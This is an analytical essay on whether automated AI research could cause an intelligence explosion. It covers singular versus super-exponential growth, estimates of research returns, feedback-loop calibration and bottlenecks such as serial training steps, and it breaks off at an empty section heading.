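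In a model with discrete steps, system *n* produces system *n* + 1, and capability changes from *A*ₙ to *A*ₙ₊₁ = *A*ₙ + *f*(*A*ₙ). If capability grew continuously at the rate *f*(*A*) = *A*², it would become infinite at a finite date. With the same *f* in discrete steps, capability starting from 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442. At one step a year, it grows more than three-millionfold in five years. But it is still finite on every date, because each step adds a finite amount and only finitely many steps happen before any date. The same holds for any *f*, however steep, as long as the steps do not get shorter.

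Let *T*ₙ be the generation time of the *n*th cycle. Ord proves that growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- *T*₁ + *T*₂ + *T*₃ + … is finite, so that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite time.
- *A*ₙ grows without bound as *n* increases.

Ord calls the condition on time the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes divide a finite journey into endless steps. Both conditions are necessary. If the cycle times add up to infinity, only finitely many cycles finish before any given date, so capability is still finite on that date. If capability has an upper limit, infinitely many cycles cannot take it past that limit. Together the conditions are sufficient, because all the cycles finish by a fixed date and capability passes every finite level by then.

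Exceeding one condition cannot make up for failing the other. A curve becomes vertical when its gradient, the rise divided by the run, becomes infinite. A larger gain increases the rise of a step but not its run, which is the time between advances, so the gradient stays finite. The gradient can exceed every limit by a fixed date only if the run shrinks towards zero.

Ord illustrates the point with two extreme processes. In one, the *n*th cycle takes 1/*n* years and multiplies capability, *A*, by 2 to the power *A*. The cycle times 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … add up to infinity, so growth is not singular. In the other, the *n*th cycle takes slightly less time, 1/*n*¹·⁰¹ years, and adds only 1/*n* to *A*. The cycle times have a finite sum but the gains add up to infinity, so growth is singular.

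If both processes start at *A* = 1, four cycles take just over two years in either. By then the non-singular process has reached a number with 620 digits, while the singular one has reached about 3.1 and will need roughly another 98 years to become infinite. "Singular" therefore describes how a process ends and can be a poor guide to how fast it grows over any period people would care about.

Real laboratories run several loops at once rather than in separate generations, and improvements from one arrive in the middle of another. Ord shows that the result does not depend on clean steps. In his model, capability changes continuously, and today's rate of improvement depends on the capability of *T* months ago. With a fixed delay, this model can produce super-exponential growth but never a singularity.

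Burtsev reaches a similar limit with a different model, in which a small gain in capability leads, after a delay τ, to a gain *R* times as large. If *R* exceeds 1, gains grow from cycle to cycle. More research effort speeds up this growth, but only up to a rate of (ln *R*)/τ. With *R* = 2 and a delay of six months, a small gain can double at most once every six months, however many researchers or chips the laboratory adds.

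### Three schedules compared

Suppose every cycle doubles capability and the first takes two years. On the halving schedule, each cycle takes half as long as the last, as in Yudkowsky's series. On the 2/*n* schedule, the *n*th cycle takes 2/*n* years, so the cycles last 2 years, 1 year, 8 months, 6 months and so on. On the floor schedule, the cycle length halves until it reaches three months, then stays constant. The table shows how many years each schedule takes to reach a given number of doublings.

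| Doublings | Capability (start = 1) | Halving | 2/*n* | Three-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 3.67 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.75 | 4.17 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.88 | 4.57 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024 | Just under 4 | 5.86 | 5.25 |
| 20 | About 1 million | Just under 4 | 7.2 | 7.75 |
| 100 | A 31-digit number | Just under 4 | 10.4 | 27.75 |

Only the halving schedule produces a singularity. On the 2/*n* schedule the cycles also shrink towards zero, but so slowly that their total length grows without limit. The first 100 cycles take 10.4 years, and the first 1,000 take about 15. Growth is still faster than exponential, because each doubling takes less time than the one before.

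On the floor schedule, the first four doublings take 3.75 years. After that, the time between doublings stops shrinking and stays at three months, so capability grows exponentially, by a factor of 16 each year. The computing industry of Solomonoff's day, which halved its prices every four years, would have needed 16 years for the same gain.

### The phases of an explosion

Ord thinks a floor on the generation time is likely, because some minimum time has to pass before any loop delivers an improvement. If each cycle also multiplies capability by a constant factor, he expects an intelligence explosion to pass through four phases:

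1. Human researchers drive exponential growth at their own pace.
2. AI takes over more of the research and the generation time falls. The growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential.
3. The generation time reaches its floor. Growth is exponential again, at the speed of machines.
4. Capability approaches a ceiling, and growth slows to a plateau.

Under the floor schedule, capability doubles every two years in the human phase, or grows 41 per cent a year. Growth then accelerates over a few short cycles until capability is multiplying by 16 each year. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, the machine-speed phase can last only about four years, from year 3.75 to year 7.75, and growth would slow before that phase ends.

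An intelligence explosion could stop before it reaches the limit of intelligence itself, leaving machines far from all-knowing. Ord suggests three possible reasons: the best possible silicon chip or neural network may fall far short of what physics allows, the training data may lack information on many subjects, or the first system may have weaknesses its successors never overcome.

Growth in the machine-speed phase is exponential only if each cycle multiplies capability by a constant factor. If each cycle added a fixed amount, growth would be linear once cycle length reached its floor. If each cycle multiplied capability by more than the last, as in the series 1, 2, 6, 42, growth would stay super-exponential even though the cycles had stopped shrinking. The floor still rules out singular growth. Ord finds the constant factor plausible but offers no measurement to support it.

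Advances can come much closer together even if the process is not singular or super-exponential. If AI made all AI research ten times as fast, with no further feedback, a laboratory would make ten years of human-speed progress every year, and advances that would have come five years apart would come six months apart. The gap would shrink once and then stay the same, whereas in the acceleration phase it keeps shrinking. Ord warns that even a single speed-up of this size could be dangerous.

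### Why doubling time is not enough

Researchers usually report AI progress as a doubling time, which they can read off a chart without knowing how long a research cycle takes. Doubling time combines the length of a cycle with its gain:

*D*ₙ = *T*ₙ / log₂(*A*ₙ/*A*ₙ₋₁).

A one-second cycle that doubles capability has the same doubling time as a two-second cycle that quadruples it. If every cycle takes exactly a year, and successive cycles multiply capability by 2, 4, 16 and 256, the doubling times are 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. No singularity follows, although these times resemble the start of the four-year series. Because each cycle still takes a year, the doubling time halves only once a year, however many doublings the year contains, rather than with every doubling as in the four-year series.

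A doubling time that falls towards zero therefore indicates super-exponential growth, but we need to know the generation time to tell whether growth could be singular. Ord therefore suggests requiring the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it, in which a model practises on tasks that software can grade.

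Even a complete record of generation times so far could not show whether the process will become singular. The halving and floor schedules are identical for the first four doublings. An observer at year 3.75 would have seen the cycle fall from two years to three months, but could not tell from the data whether the next one would take three months or six weeks. The Zeno condition depends on the whole endless series, and any finite number of early cycles is compatible with either a finite or an infinite total time. A process that looks slow today could also become singular later if its cycles started to shrink fast enough.

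Rising growth rates are also inconclusive. Ord gives the example of a measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the month after. In the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ᵖ, a growth rate that rises with capability implies that *p* is above 1, and therefore a singularity. But if the growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, capability after *t* months would be about *e* to the power 0.05*t*² times its starting level. It would increase roughly 1,300-fold in the first year but remain finite on every date.

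Measures of AI capability are far too rough to show whether *p* is slightly above or slightly below 1. With the same starting values as in the table of exponents, capability after 20 years would be 132 if *p* were 0.99, 148 if it were 1 and 169 if it were 1.01. Only the last of these curves ever becomes infinite, and not until year 400. An estimate of *p* is still evidence for explosive growth if it is well above 1, or against it if it is well below. Ord treats such estimates as limited evidence, to be weighed with the trend in *p* and with how far and how quickly the generation time can fall.

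### Measures that reach infinity harmlessly

All of this assumes that *A* measures the right thing, and the choice of measure can change the apparent type of growth. The Elo ratings of chess programs, for example, have risen roughly linearly. Elo is a logarithmic scale on which a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds. Neither scale is obviously the correct one. Similarly, growth can be super-exponential on one scale but not on the logarithm of that scale.

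Whether growth is singular depends less on the choice of scale. If a number becomes infinite at some date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. Ord shows that if two measures can only grow without bound together, a singularity in one is also a singularity in the other. This can fail when one of the measures has a maximum.

If a system fails on 4 per cent of its tasks and improves by one percentage point a year, its success rate rises in a straight line from 96 to 100 per cent in four years. Its average number of tasks per failure rises from 25 to 33, 50 and 100, then becomes infinite in year 4. This number, *A*, exactly follows the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ᵖ, with *p* = 2. That matches the mathematics of an intelligence explosion, although the system has only stopped making mistakes on one kind of task.

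Ord compares this to a confusion in physics. The equations for a black hole contain infinities at its edge and at its centre, and physicists took decades to establish that the one at the edge, unlike the one at the centre, came from the choice of coordinates.

He puts METR's time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, in the same category as the number of tasks per failure. The time horizon is how long skilled people need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. It could become infinite if a model were perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in the test, but that model might still be poor at learning on the job or at original ideas, and other systems might do much harder work with far less computation. A longer time horizon also does not by itself shorten the next research cycle, because it doesn't measure how fast the model works.

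Algorithmic efficiency, the measure in most of the economic models, has a weaker form of the same problem. Greater efficiency lets a laboratory run more AI researchers on the same chips, so it can feed back into research as the equation describes. But Ord points out that this is an explosion of labour, which need not make any single researcher more intelligent. He regards such models as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent. However, much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a program can check, so even unlimited computing power might not make today's methods succeed in fields where that isn't possible.

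## Whether research gains exceed the rising difficulty of new ideas

Better AI systems can do more research, but each discovery leaves fewer easy ones. In the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ᵖ, the percentage growth rate of *A* rises only if the added research outweighs the growing difficulty by enough to put the exponent *p* above 1. Economists have studied the growing difficulty of research for decades, mostly in fields where people do all the work.

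### Ideas get harder to find

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms. It treated growth as the effective number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher produces. Effort was rising substantially while productivity was falling sharply. The study's best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. Keeping up that pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. According to The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017), an earlier version of the study found that research productivity in semiconductors falls by about 6.8 per cent a year, halving every ten years.

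In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. A billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

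Thorstad grants that machines might escape part of this problem. Human researchers have to master more and more existing knowledge before they can add to it, and machines are good at storing knowledge. But he argues that AI researchers would also run out of easy discoveries, because each one made leaves fewer for any researcher to find.

Chip companies kept Moore's law going by hiring more researchers. Proponents of an intelligence explosion argue that AI research could produce its own extra researchers, because a laboratory can run more copies of a more efficient model on the same chips. Progress would accelerate if the supply of researchers grew fast enough to outweigh the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.

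### Jones's equation

The economist Charles Jones, one of the authors of the Moore's law study, published a model of innovation in 1995 that Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*^λ *A*^(1−β).

- *A* is algorithmic efficiency, and d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which it improves.
- *L* is the amount of research labour.
- δ is a constant that sets the overall pace.
- λ measures how well extra researchers add to progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is 0.6, they make only 52 per cent more, for example because some of them duplicate each other's work.
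- β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed number of researchers can keep up a constant percentage growth rate. If β is 0.5, the growth rate they can achieve falls by 29 per cent each time *A* doubles.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. The amount of labour is the computing power available to run them, *K*, multiplied by their efficiency, so *L* = *KA*. This assumes that models become cheaper to run at the same rate as they become cheaper to train. The equation becomes

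d*A*/d*t* = δ*K*^λ *A*^(1+λ−β).

If *K* is fixed, this is the equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*ᵖ with *p* = 1 + λ − β. Ord treats estimates of *p* as limited evidence about an explosion. The exponent exceeds 1 exactly when the returns to research, *r* = λ/β, are greater than 1. When research effort grows steadily, *r* is the number of times efficiency doubles each time cumulative effort doubles.

Each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, *r* (λ/β) is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 7 per cent less time than the last. If the first takes six months, the tenth takes a little over three. With the same λ and first doubling time but β = 0.8, *r* is 0.75, each doubling takes about 15 per cent more time than the last, and the tenth takes 21 months. Progress accelerates when *r* is above 1, but how sharply depends on the difference between λ and β. With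 λ = 1 and β = 0.83, *r* is again 1.2, but each doubling takes 11 per cent less time than the last.

Falling research productivity means only that β is above zero. Acceleration fails under the much stronger condition that β is at least as large as λ, which Moore's law doesn't meet. Between 1971 and 2014, the period Thorstad cites, research effort rose 18-fold, or slightly more than four doublings. Transistor density, at one doubling every two years, doubled about 21 times. Dividing density doublings by effort doublings gives an *r* of about 5, far above the threshold of 1, even though chip research is the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. These returns did not produce explosive growth because people did the research, and their number does not double when chips improve.

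### Estimates of *r* for software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimated *r* for AI software in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their example, AI researchers write papers at a fixed rate, and each doubling of software efficiency doubles the number of researchers the same hardware can run. If the first doubling requires two papers, the second six and the third eighteen, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows because the work triples each time while the workforce only doubles, which corresponds to an *r* of 0.63. If the work grows by only half each time, *r* is 1.7 and the doublings get shorter.

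Researchers estimate *r* from history by comparing growth in efficiency with growth in research effort, usually measured by the number of people working in the field. Most of the software estimates that Eth and Davidson collected come from the research group Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming, a method of optimisation | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
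| Reinforcement learning, by amount of training data | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | About 4, very rough |
| Graphics chips, 2006–2022 | About 5 |
| Computing hardware in general | About 7 |

Forethought considers image recognition more relevant to advanced AI than the other fields Epoch AI analysed. The estimate of *r* for image recognition runs from 0.8 at the 5th percentile to 2.4 at the 95th, so it could be above or below 1. Epoch AI's preliminary analysis suggested that *r* was at least as high for language models. The figure for algorithms in general is an efficiency gain of 28 per cent a year divided by growth of about 7 per cent a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees, so it is a poor measure of the work that went into any particular algorithm.

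These estimates mostly measure how much less computing a system needs to reach the same result. They leave out gains from fine-tuning and from the software around a model, which Eth and Davidson think could as much as double *r*. They also leave out new abilities, which could plausibly double it again. Eth and Davidson's best guess is therefore that *r* is now between about 1 and 4.

They then reduce the range to between about 0.5 and 2 for a world in which hardware stops growing. Past researchers had more computing power every year, both for running experiments and for trying methods that only work at large scale, so some of the progress that the estimates attribute to people may have come from the extra hardware. But greater efficiency reduces the computing power each experiment needs, and AI researchers might design better experiments.

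Eth and Davidson conclude that, after full automation, progress on fixed hardware is "at least decently likely" to accelerate if people do not stop it, but that nobody can be confident either way. This is a fair reading of a range that extends proportionally as far above 1 as below it. The evidence for the range is weaker than the number of fields suggests, because the upward and downward adjustments are both judgements, and either is large enough to change the answer.

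### How much progress could fit into a year

Full automation would also give research a one-time speedup, whatever the value of *r*. Eth and Davidson point out that the computing power needed to train a leading model could then run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it. They estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, and guess that using these copies as researchers could cut this to a month or two. After that, *r* determines whether research speeds up further or slows down.

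The table gives the result in years of software progress at the current pace, based on a first doubling that takes one month. The calculation sets λ to 1, holds hardware and *r* constant, and treats each improvement as helping research immediately.

| *r* | Length of second doubling | Doublings in the first year | Years of progress at the current pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 months | 3.7 | 1.9 |
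| 0.7 | 1.3 months | 5.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1 month | 12 | 6 |
| 1.1 | 0.94 months | 21 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 months | No finite value | Infinite after 9.2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 months | No finite value | Infinite after 3.4 months |

Even an acceleration that fizzles out could bring two or three years of software progress in one year. Forethought compares growth at *r* = 0.7 with the current yearly growth in AI capacity from all sources, including more and better hardware. Unlike current growth, growth at *r* = 0.7 would start from systems that could already do all AI research.

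Raising *r* from 1 to 1.2 increases the progress from six years' worth to an infinite amount. That 0.2 difference is far smaller than the error in any of the estimates of *r*. Progress would also stay finite if every cycle had a minimum length.

Eth and Davidson expect *r* to fall eventually to zero as software approaches the best that a fixed amount of hardware can do. They see no reason why this limit should be just above the level of the first fully automated researchers. Human intelligence is probably not the highest possible, and training those systems will most likely take far more computation than a human brain uses while growing up, which would leave room for more efficient learning. If such a limit exists, *r* is more likely to exceed 1 when automation comes early, before people have made the easier improvements.

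An explosion could be large even if returns declined throughout it. Suppose λ is 1 and β starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.05 with every doubling, so that *r* falls from 2 to 1 over ten doublings. If the first doubling takes a month, all ten take slightly less than four months and multiply efficiency by about a thousand. After that, each doubling takes longer than the last.

### Measuring the loop while people still do research

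An *r* above 1 guarantees acceleration only if AI does all the research. In the laboratories of 2026, people and AI systems share the work, and doubling a model's efficiency does not double the research effort. Cunningham and colleagues derive a condition that covers this case. Progress in AI capabilities is self-sustaining if the product of three factors exceeds 1:

returns to research × response of research effort to capabilities × response of capabilities to algorithmic efficiency > 1.

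Each response is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1 per cent. With full automation and *L* = *KA*, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises research effort by 1 per cent. The last two factors therefore multiply to 1, and the condition reduces to *r* > 1.

They calculate the returns to research, *r*, by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by that of research effort. They use an estimate that efficiency tripled each year, and assume that research effort did too, because staff numbers at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year and computing capacity grew slightly more than threefold. This gives an *r* of 1.

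To estimate how much capabilities improve as algorithms become more efficient, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. A model's score rises by about 6.5 points when its training compute is multiplied by *e* (about 2.7). They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as an equivalent amount of extra compute, so a gain of one point takes about 15 per cent more algorithmic efficiency.

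There is almost no evidence on the remaining factor, the response of research effort to capabilities, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate how large it would have to be for the loop to sustain itself. Given the other two values, one more point on the index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from the older model to the newer one made its research at least 15 per cent more productive.

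The actual gain in engineers' productivity is estimated at about 9 per cent for each point that a model's score rises. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, compounded.

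Multiplying the three factors gives a loop strength of about 0.56. At that strength, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by about 48 per cent, but a self-sustaining loop (*r* = 1) requires research effort to double too. To meet that threshold over the same 16 points, productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold instead of fourfold.

### How firm the two percentages are

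The observed 9 per cent is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, because staff were judging their own productivity. If the true gain was twofold, each point added only about 4 per cent. Research needs computing power as well as labour, so total research output also rises by less than the engineers' speed-up. The fourfold figure comes from Anthropic's report on another model, Claude Mythos Preview, so it doesn't match the 16-point difference exactly.

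The average may also understate the effect of the latest gains. Cunningham and colleagues believe that the effect of each extra point has been growing, and note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the effect had risen in a straight line from zero over the 16 points, an average of 9 per cent would mean that the latest point was worth about 17 per cent, which is above the threshold. If the total gain were twofold, the latest point would be worth about 9 per cent. Their conclusion that the loop is strengthening but not yet self-sustaining describes the period since early 2025 as a whole, and is weaker evidence about the newest models.

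The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms have improved. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of that rate, which lead to very different thresholds if research effort triples every year in each case.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | *r* | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold (pretraining at the largest scale) | 0.8 | 18% |
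| 3-fold (pretraining) | 1 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold (all stages of development) | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold (all stages of development) | 2.1 | 7% |

With the tenfold estimate, the observed 9 per cent would already be enough. But that estimate dates from 2026, and research effort may have grown much faster than threefold by then. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If total effort also grew tenfold a year, *r* would fall back to 1 and the threshold would return to 15 per cent. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how they divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI researchers, so outsiders cannot calculate this growth properly.

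The method also assumes that a better algorithm gives the same benefit at every scale. Cunningham and colleagues cite earlier work that found algorithmic progress has mostly benefited large training runs. They illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability is training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic efficiency, whichever is smaller. A laboratory with 100 units of compute would double its capability by raising efficiency from 50 to 100, but raising efficiency further to 1,000 would have no effect until the laboratory had more compute.

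This pattern would be a serious obstacle to an intelligence explosion on fixed hardware, but it may reflect what researchers chose to look for. Laboratories expected more compute every year, so they had little reason to develop methods that make better use of small training runs. AI researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have a strong incentive to develop them.

Estimates of *r* come from human research, and AI researchers may run out of ideas sooner. In a METR experiment, AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors had needed about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent of speed-up. The agents' first improvements were cheap, but progress roughly stopped after they had spent a few thousand dollars. This was a single run, but it suggests that a laboratory can't multiply its research effort simply by running existing agents for longer.

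All these calculations hold computing power and data fixed, but AI may also earn money that pays for more of both. Cunningham and colleagues add the strength of these economic loops to that of the research loop, and only the total has to exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. A research loop with a strength of 0.56 could then contribute to self-sustaining acceleration, although the economic loops would take longer to act.

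In August 2025, METR asked forecasters how likely it was that effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among experts and 8 per cent among superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction. The survey preceded most of the productivity gains that Cunningham and colleagues use.

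### Thorstad's doubts and Yudkowsky's reply

The philosophical dispute about an intelligence explosion predates these estimates and concerns a much longer period of growth. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* considers three cases for the returns to self-improvement. In the most pessimistic case, ability rises only with the logarithm of the work invested. An AI that puts in 1,000 units of work gains 6.908 units of ability, and adding those units to its work raises the gain only to 6.915. In this case, millions of artificial John von Neumanns would achieve little more than a single one would.

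In a middle case, AI joins an economy that already reinvests its discoveries, and gradually raises that economy's growth rate. Yudkowsky argued for the third case, an explosion. Human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so better brains had not become exponentially harder to produce. People have also never been able to use their inventions to enlarge or speed up their own brains. An AI could do the equivalent, so Yudkowsky expected its growth to be much steeper than human civilisation's.

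Yudkowsky introduced the idea of a threshold with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942, but warned that he was not arguing by analogy. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons appeared after a delay. If the neutrons released immediately had reached the same ratio on their own, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The physicist Enrico Fermi could control the reaction because he understood it well enough to predict when it would cross the threshold. Yudkowsky noted that nobody understands the improvement of intelligence that well.

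Thorstad believes that the burden of proof lies with those who predict an intelligence explosion. Their prediction requires growth to keep accelerating until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, so evidence of current rapid growth is not enough. He cites a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated the accelerating growth of the world's population and had it reach infinity in 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100. Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits to slow any long process of self-improvement.

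Thorstad also uses Moore's law against the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defended the intelligence explosion in a 2014 book. Bostrom models the growth rate of an AI's intelligence as the design effort going into it divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for one more unit of intelligence. He assumed that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, and supported this by supposing that roughly constant effort had kept AI systems doubling in capacity every 18 months. Thorstad replies that effort on chips rose 18-fold, and infers that recalcitrance has been rising.

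Thorstad is right that the research effort rose, but the chip data alone do not show that intelligence became harder to increase. Each doubling of transistor density took about 14 per cent more researchers than the last, but it also added twice as many transistors, so the effort for each additional transistor fell steeply. Thorstad's conclusion needs the separate claim that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

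There is good evidence that performance grows much more slowly than computing power. *Against the singularity hypothesis* cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. The number of transistors in the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, too, each further 6.5 points takes 2.7 times as much compute.

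This pattern does not rule out acceleration. The feedback depends on how much more research a laboratory gets from each additional point on the index. If every point raises research effort by more than 15 per cent, a straight line on the index is compatible with accelerating progress. In their calibration, Cunningham and colleagues express Thorstad's objection as a quantity that laboratories could measure, and so far their estimate supports his objection.

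The estimates also count against the most pessimistic of Yudkowsky's cases, at least when efficiency is the measure. If returns were purely logarithmic, each doubling of cumulative effort would add a fixed amount to efficiency. In software, each doubling has historically come close to doubling efficiency or has more than doubled it. Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution adds little. He admits that his summary of it is heavily simplified, and it covers only a few steps, all at or below the human level. Thorstad similarly objects to Chalmers's use of Turing, because a high return at one point on a curve is no evidence that high returns will continue.

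Estimates of *r* have this weakness too, because they describe research that people have already completed. They make a temporary acceleration plausible but do not support the sustained growth that Thorstad has in mind. Efficiency is also different from intelligence. If the present relationship holds, a thousandfold gain in efficiency would add about 45 points on the index, nearly three times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. No one has established how far beyond the most intelligent human that would take a machine.

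It is easier to find out whether the loop has crossed the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues would like to see a randomised trial that measures how much extra capability raises productivity. A laboratory could give some research teams a model that scores one point higher than the model other teams use, and check whether the teams with the higher-scoring model get about 15 per cent more research done.

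## What keeps a research cycle from shrinking

Suppose a research cycle takes 100 days. Researchers, human or artificial, spend 60 of those days thinking and writing code and 40 waiting for experiments to finish. If they think and code ten times as fast, the 60 days become 6 and the cycle takes 46. Even if thinking and coding took no time, the cycle would still take 40 days, so the largest possible speed-up is 2.5 times. Jones's equation has no such limit, because it allows enough research labour to produce any rate of progress.

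*AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) applies Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, to science. If a fraction *f* of the work becomes *S* times as fast, the whole becomes 1/(1 − *f* + *f*/*S*) times as fast. However large *S* grows, the result stays below 1/(1 − *f*), which is 2.5 when *f* is 0.6. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, by the economist Benjamin Jones, considers the strength of the bottlenecks as well as the share of tasks that AI performs and its productivity at them. Amdahl's law assumes the strongest kind of bottleneck, in which no amount of thinking can replace time spent waiting, although researchers can sometimes run fewer experiments by thinking harder.

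### Speed, numbers and judgement

AI can add research ability by thinking faster, running many copies at once, or better judging which ideas to try. Faster thinking shortens the 60 days but not the 40 days.

More copies shorten the cycle only where the work can be divided among them. If ten copies can share half of the 60 days' work and the other half must be done in order, the cycle takes 30 + 3 + 40 = 73 days. With enough computing power to test all the ideas, copies can also pursue separate ideas side by side, which gives the laboratory more results per cycle but doesn't shorten the cycle.

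Better judgement reduces the number of cycles needed for a success. If each cycle takes 100 days, a laboratory that tries one idea per cycle and succeeds one time in five needs an average of 500 days per success. If better judgement raises the success rate to one in two, the average falls to 200 days. Infinitely fast thinking with the old success rate would also bring the average down to 200 days, by shortening each cycle to 40 days.

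Judgement may be the hardest of the three for AI to acquire. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which both optimists and sceptics separated having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for machines. Two participants thought that generating ideas was easy but telling good ones from bad was hard. Another said that most research ideas are mediocre while a few are very valuable. If so, generating more ideas without a way to rank them would mainly lengthen a laboratory's queue of experiments.

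Until AI can do every research task, people will also slow research down. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as a set of tasks that all have to advance together. A 1 per cent improvement in technology gives the laboratory η per cent more AI research from each unit of compute and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ per cent. If μ is 0.5, doubling the level of technology would reduce that share from 10 per cent to about 7. Running more copies of the AI doesn't change the share, so research only reaches the point of waiting for people sooner. The model deliberately leaves out limits on compute for experiments and training, which would remain even once AI could do every task.

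### Steps that have to follow one another

The 40 days of waiting can have two causes. Experiments may be queuing for chips, in which case more chips would help, or a calculation may be waiting for the result of an earlier one. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), Phil Trammell, the head of economics at Epoch AI, calls the second cause serial depth. He notes that more computing power lets a laboratory run more experiments at once, but only better technology, such as faster chips, shortens each one.

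The adjustments in a training run must happen in sequence because each one starts from the result of the previous one. If a run needs a million adjustments and each takes at least one second, the run lasts at least eleven and a half days, however many chips the laboratory owns.

The usual reply is that AI can shorten training as well. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) estimates the effect for a laboratory that has automated all its research. On its central estimate, software has to double in efficiency about five times before research goes twice as fast. The laboratory can then use a sixth doubling to train an equally capable model with half the computation, and so in half the time. The whole cycle therefore takes half as long after about six doublings instead of five, and progress still accelerates, but a little more slowly. If research speed doubled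 with each doubling in software efficiency, retraining would raise the requirement from one doubling to two, a much larger delay in proportion.

In this calculation, training times are already falling gradually before research is fully automated. Forethought also modelled a laboratory that automates research suddenly, while training runs are still long and software is improving about ten times as fast as in early 2025. The table shows how many months it takes for software efficiency to become infinite in the model.

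| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run of 30 days | First run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Training runs typically took about three months when Forethought published these figures, and runs of that length roughly triple the time to the explosion. Forethought therefore thought an explosion would probably take more than ten months, unless training runs had become shorter beforehand or large gains came from changes that need no retraining. These include more efficient ways to run a finished model and better software around it. A laboratory can also keep doing research while the next model trains.

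Using efficiency gains to save time works only as long as halving the computation halves the time. In the example of a million adjustments, making each one simpler saves no time once the one-second minimum applies, but halving the number of adjustments still shortens the process. Forethought acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if laboratories cannot divide training among enough chips. Any fixed minimum would also limit how short the cycle could get, which would rule out the infinite values in the table, though growth could remain very fast.

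### Chips for experiments

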